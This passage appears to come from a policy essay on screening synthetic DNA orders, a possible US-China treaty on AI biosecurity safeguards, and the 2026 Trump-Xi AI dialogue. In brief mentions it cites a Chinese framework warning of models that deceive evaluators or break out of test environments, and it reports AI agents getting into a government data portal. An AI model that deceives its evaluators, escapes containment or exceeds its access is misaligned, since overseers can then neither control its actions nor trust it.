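A second customer orders something that does match. Gammack, who runs a company that sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that staff then look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason for the order. If the staff can't establish a good reason, they refuse the order, and under stricter schemes they also report it to the authorities.

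Comparing sequences is cheap, and free software can do it. Checking customers costs more, because someone has to look through publications, affiliations and sanctions lists. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer and AI-assisted review cost $1.18. A typical gene order costs between $70 and $210, so human review would add 7% to 20% to the cost of a new customer's first order, and AI-assisted review would add less than 2%.

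The guide is by staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, including some on screening. With research partners, they compared DNA orders with more than 200 other points where governments might obstruct an attacker, and found none as promising. An order for DNA shows who is buying and what they want, while an order for pipettes reveals almost nothing about the buyer's purpose.

### Why it might suit rivals

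Screening requires very little of AI developers, because DNA suppliers do the work. This may help explain why the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 asking American legislators to make screening mandatory, as The Decoder reported in *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. But many suppliers want a law too. Gammack describes screening today as largely an honour system, in which a company that skips the checks can win an order from one that doesn't.

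Individual companies bear that competitive loss, and a national law would remove most of it within a country. The loss between countries seems small. ChinaTalk notes that ordering DNA takes days while developing a drug takes years, so a short delay for a few orders would do little to decide which country leads in biotechnology. ChinaTalk therefore treats screening as a case for demonstrated cooperation.

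A state would still gain from an agreement, because a foreign supplier can fill an order that a domestic one has refused. Screening also works whichever AI model the buyer used, including open-weight models that nobody can withdraw after release.

van der Kley (2026), in *Voluntary Weapons Control*, is more sceptical about governments' motives. He argues that biological weapons have traditionally been ineffective on the battlefield, so states have had limited interest in really regulating the technologies behind them. Two decades of mostly voluntary screening fit his account. Recent laws and proposals suggest that interest is growing, though so far mainly in the West.

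### How much of the market two states would cover

IFP's guide counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. ChinaTalk's figure of about 34% for China probably comes from the same count or a similar one. If China and the United States both enforced screening perfectly, they would cover 58% of these companies, or 69% with the EU.

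The guide sets a target of more than 80% screening coverage by 2030. Its model, developed with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande, follows someone trying to buy dangerous DNA, who might give up before ordering, be refused, be reported to the police, or succeed. In the model, screening does little good when only a few suppliers do it, but the benefit rises quickly once coverage passes 50–60%. A treaty between the two rivals would therefore bring coverage into the range where screening starts to matter, but reaching the target would also require other countries to join or suppliers elsewhere to screen voluntarily.

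ChinaTalk also states that companies with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily, though the origin of that figure is unclear. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a map by IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit in Geneva, that lists only 69 of more than 700 suppliers as having publicly identifiable screening. Both figures could be right, because a few large companies hold most of the capacity, some suppliers may screen without advertising it, and the 700 presumably include many that make only short pieces of DNA. But an attacker needs only one small order, so the share of suppliers that screen matters more than the share of capacity.

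Screening can also be poor. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which most of the suppliers that researchers approached, including members of the main industry body, shipped material they should have questioned. Specialists disputed the test's methods, but according to IFP's guide, unpublished studies also found inadequate screening across the industry.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's estimate of a £3.50 return on each pound Britain spends is based on a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years, according to IFP's guide. That implies costs of about £60 million a year and benefits of about £210 million. The benefits depend on how likely an attack is and how often screening would prevent one, both of which have been hard to estimate. The guide acknowledges that nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

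### The rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy, 15 months after the deadline President Trump had set. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The rule also covers benchtop synthesisers, which are small machines that make DNA in a laboratory. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

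To qualify, suppliers must use screening software that the federal standards agency, NIST, has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The previous framework, from 2024, only required suppliers to attest that they screened, but NIST will now test them. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

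The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, so a supplier that sells only to private customers has no new duty to screen. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American work on human pathogens has no federal funding. A later administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding".

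Specialists gave qualified approval to the new US rules on synthetic DNA, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money it needs. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder, though he finds some of its wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries that it applies only in the United States and doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic too.

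Congress could extend screening rules to the private market. A bipartisan Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In November NTI urged the sponsors of S. 3741 and a House bill, H.R. 10197, to merge the two and aim to pass the result early in the next Congress, which starts in January 2027.

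*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that China has no national screening rule. However, large Chinese suppliers such as BGI and Tsingke have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body whose members promise to screen orders and customers. According to ChinaTalk, parts of China's Biosecurity Law could plausibly support a screening requirement, and China might find customer checks easier than the United States would because it already verifies most people's identities.

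| Place | Position in late 2026 | Must every supplier screen? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Condition of federal research funding | No |
| China | Voluntary industry scheme | No |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Yes, if adopted, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance | No |
| New Zealand | Bill under consideration, but stalled | Yes, if passed |

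Mehta and Hopkins think American buying power could spread screening without a treaty. The United States buys about 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers have good reason to meet its standards. IFP's guide mentions a German supplier that began using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

This would probably work well for exporters. It gives no incentive to a Chinese supplier that sells only at home, and Beijing would have no say in the standard. But it provides half of a reciprocal arrangement, since a Chinese company that wants federally funded American customers will presumably have to pass NIST's tests. A treaty could let Chinese officials test American suppliers on the same terms.

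### How each state could check the other

The states would first need to agree on what suppliers must catch. Companies and regulators use different lists and rules for escalating a suspicious order. A 2024 international standard, ISO 20688-2, sets requirements for screening, and an industry consortium has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk. The two governments could adopt part of that work as a common core and add to it later. IBBIS also offers free screening software, which it hosts in Switzerland so that the software doesn't appear to belong to any one country's system.

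Zakaria and colleagues warn against setting the first standard so high that weaker suppliers give up. They suggest starting with basic sequence checks, simple customer checks and good records, then adding harder requirements. Starting this way also suits rivals, because inspectors can verify the basic duties fairly easily.

Auditors could visit suppliers to confirm that the software is running, that someone follows up its warnings, and that the company keeps records. They could measure a supplier's performance with agreed test orders, without seeing customers' real orders, which are commercially sensitive because they may show what a drug company is developing.

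To test a supplier, a neutral body would order a harmless sequence that both governments had agreed suppliers must flag. It would place the order under an arranged identity, wait for the supplier's decision, and cancel before anything shipped. IFP counts about 66 suppliers of gene-length DNA in China and about 50 in the United States. Testing each Chinese supplier four times a year would take 264 orders. Even if the testers paid $210 for each order, they would spend only about $55,000 a year, plus staff costs.

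Such a programme would find bad suppliers more reliably than slightly careless ones. A supplier that missed half of all dangerous orders would fail at least one of its four tests in 94% of years. One that missed a tenth of them would do so in only 34% of years. Still, testing suppliers is much easier than testing Heron inside a sealed computer, because testers can see whether a supplier questions or accepts an order without any of its source code.

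The testers would need legal protection, since a foreign official who poses as a customer and orders suspicious DNA looks much like a criminal. The states would also have to keep individual results confidential. IFP's guide argues that public lists of the companies that screen would show attackers which ones to avoid. This secrecy has a political drawback, because legislators and outside experts would have to take their own government's word that the rival was complying.

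Sharing information about suspicious customers may be harder than testing. Mehta and Hopkins expect mistrust between the United States and China to hinder it, although each country might want to know if someone had sought dangerous material in the other. Each government might also suspect the other of using such warnings to learn about its scientists.

### What could still get through

Some suppliers will remain outside any scheme, and people who favour screening disagree about how much that matters. ChinaTalk argues that a single lax supplier can defeat the system for everyone. IFP's guide replies that screening also deters buyers and leaves records for investigators. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden tracker that helped American police recover stolen cars. Because thieves couldn't tell which cars had a tracker, theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer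 than 2% of cars had one.

The comparison with car theft is helpful but probably too optimistic. If 80% of suppliers screened orders and caught 90% of the dangerous ones, they would stop 72% of dangerous orders placed with randomly chosen suppliers. The rest of the protection would have to come from deterrence and police work. But a determined terrorist may be harder to deter than a car thief, and a city can tolerate some car theft more easily than a biological attack.

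Benchtop synthesisers are a second gap, because they let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order. The new American policy requires newly sold machines to run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised. It encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to replace or buy back older machines. According to IFP's guide, few benchtop synthesisers are in use today and they are likely to become more capable, so rules would be easier to introduce now than later. IFP's *Securing benchtop DNA synthesizers* calls for a security certification system, which a treaty could apply to manufacturers in both countries.

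Screening software may also miss a sequence that no list contains, because most systems look for similarity to known threats and AI tools can design proteins that resemble none of them. IFP's guide reports that companies have updated their software since researchers demonstrated this weakness. It also reports that, in a limited experiment, a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way didn't reliably keep working. Developers are now also trying to predict what a sequence would do. A treaty list would need regular updates because it too could miss new designs.

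Finally, screening can't stop someone who already has a dangerous microbe, or a government that makes its own DNA. It also doesn't change AI models. A chatbot without safeguards could still plan experiments and explain why they failed, and a company could leave its model's weights poorly guarded without breaking any screening rule. Two governments that tested each other's DNA suppliers for years would each learn how the other handles inspectors and awkward results, but nothing about the other's chatbots.

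## How far have the United States, China and Russia gone, and what holds them back?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Trump had also announced "joint guardrails" that neither government has described. The two countries have not agreed to test each other's DNA suppliers, let alone each other's chatbots. Russia seems to have no part in these arrangements.

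### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Unofficial meetings had prepared the ground, including a series that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had run since 2019, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Washington sent technical experts to Geneva while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so a discussion meant to cover AI's risks turned to politics and trade. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

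In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander don't regard this as a formal agreement. They argue that each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and that the two sides negotiated only when and where to say so. The statement included no way for either side to check on the other.

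Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their governments described the results for AI in somewhat different terms.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "protocol" on best practices, to keep AI models from non-state actors | An "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for SI incidents | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
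| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions | Closer communication on AI's risks, and AI always under human control |

AI barely featured in the official record of the Beijing summit. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's summary explicitly mentioned the contest over technology. The "protocol" comes from remarks by Bessent, the US treasury secretary. On 19 May, four days after the visit ended, China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue.

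In September the American and Chinese governments' official texts on an AI dialogue matched closely. Bessent had spent 12 hours negotiating with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, the weekend before the summit. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, has almost the same sentence with "AI" in place of "SI". Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese government kept the old one. Under either term, the two governments agreed only to exchange views, which doesn't require either of them to change anything.

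The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting are harder to reconcile. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that on 19 November Xi told Trump that their countries should guard against AI's risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua's fuller Korean-language version adds that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The next day Trump told reporters in Washington, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails." WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when anyone would negotiate them.

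Bessent also said that day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither of Xinhua's accounts mentions guardrails or military decisions. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with both American claims and may be all that the two men agreed on. As of 20 November, Washington had not published its own account of the talks, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

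Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for the first meeting of all three. In the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* lists their other pledges, on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials in international courts. The three leaders said almost nothing about newer issues such as AI, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Mỹ Trump không thu được nhiều từ cuộc gặp*. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and was not binding.

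### What they have said about biological weapons

Bessent seems to be the only senior official in these talks who has publicly put biological weapons on the agenda. On 21 September he said the next step would be to define shared protocols for critical threats, including uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors (Qazinform, *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*). Three days later NTI urged Trump and Xi to start work on AI and biological weapons immediately.

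No public commitment followed. The AI passages in the two governments' September texts don't mention biology. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. That could include tests for biological misuse, but it could also mean tests of hacking ability, which currently worries both governments more. The "joint guardrails" might also cover biology, but their text hasn't been published, so this can't be confirmed or ruled out.

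Xi's phrase about human control describes a different danger from that of a terrorist using a chatbot to plan work on a toxin, since that chatbot is under human control the whole time. Recent Chinese guidance has a similar emphasis. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns of models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, according to the technology analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. But the framework's previous version, from September 2025, did warn that AI could spread knowledge about biological and other weapons.

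Trump and Xi should meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, around the time of the BWC's annual meeting in Geneva. They have trade issues to settle, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, that the United States had stripped down the G20's agenda and saw the event largely as a setting for the two leaders. Neither government seems to have announced any plan to discuss biological weapons there.

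### What the incident channel could carry

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, although neither government seems to have announced that it is working. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks "who sits at each end" and whether an incident means a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash.

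Most discussion of the channel concerns hacking. The researcher Christopher LaRoche gives the example of one country's AI agents getting into the other's sensitive infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents did with an Australian government data portal. The first country's government would need a quick way to show that it hadn't ordered an attack. An unexplained outbreak could cause similar alarm, and a government might want to say early on that an accident or a criminal caused it.

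The most useful reports on biological risk would probably come before any outbreak. Each state could report the theft of a model above an agreed biological threshold, a long filter failure like Heron's, or good evidence that someone was trying to use AI to make a dangerous biological agent. If the two governments defined an incident by the harm it caused, as the EU and California mostly do, a failure like Heron's nine days without a filter would again go unreported.

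A channel also depends on both governments being willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister and Beijing declined. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Routine reports about small failures might help form that habit, because officials would get to know their counterparts over matters that cause little embarrassment.

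### The race for leadership and the chip controls

Trump's position on restraint has shifted. After the Beijing summit he said that AI guardrails had been on the agenda, according to The Next Web. In September he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve American leadership, but in November he announced some jointly with Xi. Bessent has been more consistent, arguing that a technological lead is America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that believes its safety depends on staying ahead sees any rule that might slow its companies as a risk.

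A lead can also make talking easier. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him "more leeway" to approve discussions, but still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The country that is behind has more reason to be wary. China has consistently rejected three-way talks on cutting nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, and it could likewise reject any treaty that limited what its AI models could do.

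On 16 November, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, including chips they rent in data centres abroad. The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* describes the aim as hindering China's ability to train leading models. Beijing threatened countermeasures. The rules also strained a 2025 understanding that Washington would hold off new technology controls while China kept supplying critical minerals. Compromise on chips became even harder because of a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage around the chipmaker Nvidia, which China's foreign ministry calls "a smear".

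Chinese scholars responded to the summit with some caution. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called it the friendliest meeting of the year, but said it wouldn't change America's choice to compete with China. "We need not harbour excessive illusions in this regard," he added. Nine days earlier, Bessent had similarly warned that "we should harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, says the United States should take concrete steps to undo the damage from the new rules. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University wants officials on both sides to carry out the leaders' existing understandings.

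A treaty on biological safeguards doesn't have to settle the argument over chips. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the two issues separate. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours tighter chip controls, as agreeing that such controls needn't rule out cooperation on AI safety. They also oppose Washington offering to sell China better chips if China restricts its open models. That offer may be becoming less attractive to China. Bessent says China has ordered few of the most advanced chips it can still buy, because it is building up its own supply.

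The summit went ahead within days of the new rules, so the two governments can evidently keep talking about AI while they fight over chips. But in July 2024 China suspended arms control and non-proliferation talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. In Shenzhen Xi again warned Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. A treaty would provide little assurance if its inspections stopped every time the two sides quarrelled over the island.

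### Suspicion of the talks themselves

Each side also has reason to question the other's motives for negotiating. Lewis thinks China may be tempted to negotiate if it believes that talks could hold back American progress, and he sees precedents in both Soviet and Chinese behaviour. A Chinese official could find evidence in McGuire's published aims that Americans want talks in order to hold back China. McGuire wants agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", in exchange for "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

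Talks can also provide intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials recommend the dialogue partly because it offers insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a sensible argument to make in Washington, where advocates of talks have to explain what the United States will gain. But people in Beijing can read it too, and it gives them a reason to send officials who know very little.

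American testers can download most Chinese models, but Chinese testers can't download the leading American ones. Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access to its Mythos model, and in June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and the related Fable 5. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but, as of July, still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. The industry analyst Paul Triolo calls Chinese access to such models "politically radioactive" in Washington. A reciprocal treaty would have to let Chinese inspectors test models like Mythos 5, at least inside a sealed computer, even though no Chinese customer may use them.

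The American and Chinese governments also oversee their own companies at different points. Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can examine training data and algorithms before a public service starts, but that no outside evaluator has a continuing role inside a laboratory while a model is in development. Amodei has proposed that role for American companies, though no American law requires it. If each country kept its own method, they would exchange different kinds of evidence, gathered at different times, and have some difficulty comparing it.

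### Accusations of secret weapons work

On 9 April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, accused NATO, and above all the United States, of breaking the BWC through more than 300 medical laboratories in Asia, Africa and Europe. He claimed the laboratories use AI and synthetic biology to develop pathogens faster. He offered no documents to support this, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), a news site in Benin. AI is a fairly recent addition to an old charge. In November 2022 Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate its claim that the United States was doing military biological work in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

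The United States makes accusations too. In its yearly arms control reports, the State Department has repeatedly accused Russia of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme and raised concerns about Chinese military research. The website where the White House published the Shenzhen declaration also has a page titled "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19". The page alleges an accident rather than a weapon, but it accuses China of hiding what happened in a laboratory, the sort of conduct an inspection treaty would have to detect.

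False accusations can do serious damage. Lewis recalls that in 1998 the United States bombed and destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making weapons. He calls the suspected weapons biological, but American officials at the time alleged that the factory was making an ingredient of nerve gas. The evidence for either claim was poor.

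Inspectors under a safeguards treaty would stay out of military laboratories, so they could not confirm or refute any of these charges. Negotiators would have to keep the treaty separate from the charges, which may be harder now that Medvedev has linked the two. If Moscow claims that American laboratories use AI to design pathogens, it can also claim that an agreement letting American companies keep their models is cover for that work.

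### A treaty, red lines or an exchange of notes

Lewis writes that the parties to an agreement must first share a sense of the danger, as Soviet and American leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when many of them also remembered the Second World War. They must then agree that the danger calls for joint action and keep the number of participants small. He doubts that these conditions hold. He thinks that the United States has lost the habit of negotiating formal agreements with its opponents, that Russia's thinking is unclear, and that China seems to believe it can manage the risk without a pause in development.

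His doubts about China's willingness to talk soon became dated. He published them on 31 August, and within four weeks Beijing had agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel. The two sides have said so little in public that it is debatable whether this amounts to the "serious discussion" he found lacking. China's wish to keep developing AI is a weak objection to a treaty on safeguards, because such a treaty wouldn't need a pause.

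Lewis is more convincing about the shared sense of danger. No event has frightened both governments about AI and biology as the Cuban missile crisis frightened Washington and Moscow about nuclear war. He thinks biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI doesn't change the reasons not to use them. He counts only two uses, one in a salad bar and one in a subway car, but this omits the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 and Japan's germ attacks on Chinese cities during the Second World War. His argument also applies better to states than to terrorists, who may not care if a disease spreads back to them.

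MacCarthy and Schonander recommend regular meetings between technical experts rather than the kind of agreement Lewis describes. They write that the two governments "should not aim at a binding treaty, or even shared norms". The experts would compare their methods of testing models and reducing risks, and biological weapons are on the short list of subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank. It resembles ChinaTalk's demonstrated cooperation, since neither side would make its conduct depend on the other's.

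Triolo agrees that the dialogue won't be about arms control, but he thinks the governments could use it to define red lines in several areas, including biosecurity and model theft. McGuire goes further and wants agreements that constrain both sides. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both proposals too ambitious for the next phase, but they accept that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might follow once a gradual process has restored a minimum of trust.

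Parallel action can't secure commitments that a state would make only if its rival made them too, such as keeping the weights of a very capable model private. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude China's policy on open models from the talks, but would welcome joint technical work on making such models safer.

The main disagreement is over whether trust has to come before commitments. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed to inspections in the 1980s because they trusted each other very little, but missiles are much easier to inspect than filters. For now, the Brookings approach seems right about the order of work, because any treaty would need agreed tests, and American and Chinese experts could start on those without one. But the approach is slow. The two governments took two and a half years to get from the Geneva meeting to the Shenzhen summit, and the published result is a promise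 to exchange views and report incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI released several generations of models in that time.

### Two states, a few or all

China officially prefers a process that includes everyone. On 28 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway for global AI for good and for all" and said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China has also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Meanwhile, governments at the G7 have discussed a US-led coalition to shape the rules. The international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024, left China out.

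Lewis, who wants as few participants as possible, thinks an agreement without China would have limited value and expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want to take part. A treaty on safeguards would cover a great deal with only the United States and China. All but one of the models in *RefusalBench* were American or Chinese, although the sample wasn't meant to be comprehensive. The two states would cover much less of the market for biological design tools, which come from many more countries.

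The number of members also affects how inspections can work. If every member inspected every other member directly, two states would need one arrangement, five would need ten, and the BWC's 189 members would need 17,766. A large treaty would therefore need an international inspectorate, like the one that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, while two rivals can manage with a joint commission.

Leaving Russia out of such a treaty would probably reduce its coverage only slightly, since none of the models in *RefusalBench* was Russian. The worry about Russia is a secret state programme, which safeguards on commercial models don't cover. Including Russia would also bring its dispute with the United States over laboratories into the negotiations, and Russian delegates have repeatedly held up the BWC talks. Russia's participation would matter more if its companies began to publish capable models,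 or if it hosted foreign models that had failed their tests.

Europe has a better claim. The EU already has stricter rules than either rival, and it could share its experience of enforcing them. European governments also resent decisions that the great powers make without them. While Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, complained of a "Yalta format", a reference to the 1945 conference where three leaders settled much of Europe's future. He was speaking about Ukraine, but a treaty in which Washington and Beijing decided which models the world could download would invite the same complaint.

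Lewis would also keep companies from taking part as the equals of states, because he fears that negotiations would turn into seminars. That is a reasonable case against letting companies vote or sign. But the chemical industry helped write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and AI developers know far better than diplomats how someone might hide a model or fake a test. They could advise both delegations without a seat of their own.

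The two governments could begin alone and let other states join once their laws met the same standard. Those states would then be joining under rules they had no part in drafting. China has often objected to such arrangements in other fields, but in this case it would have helped draft the rules.
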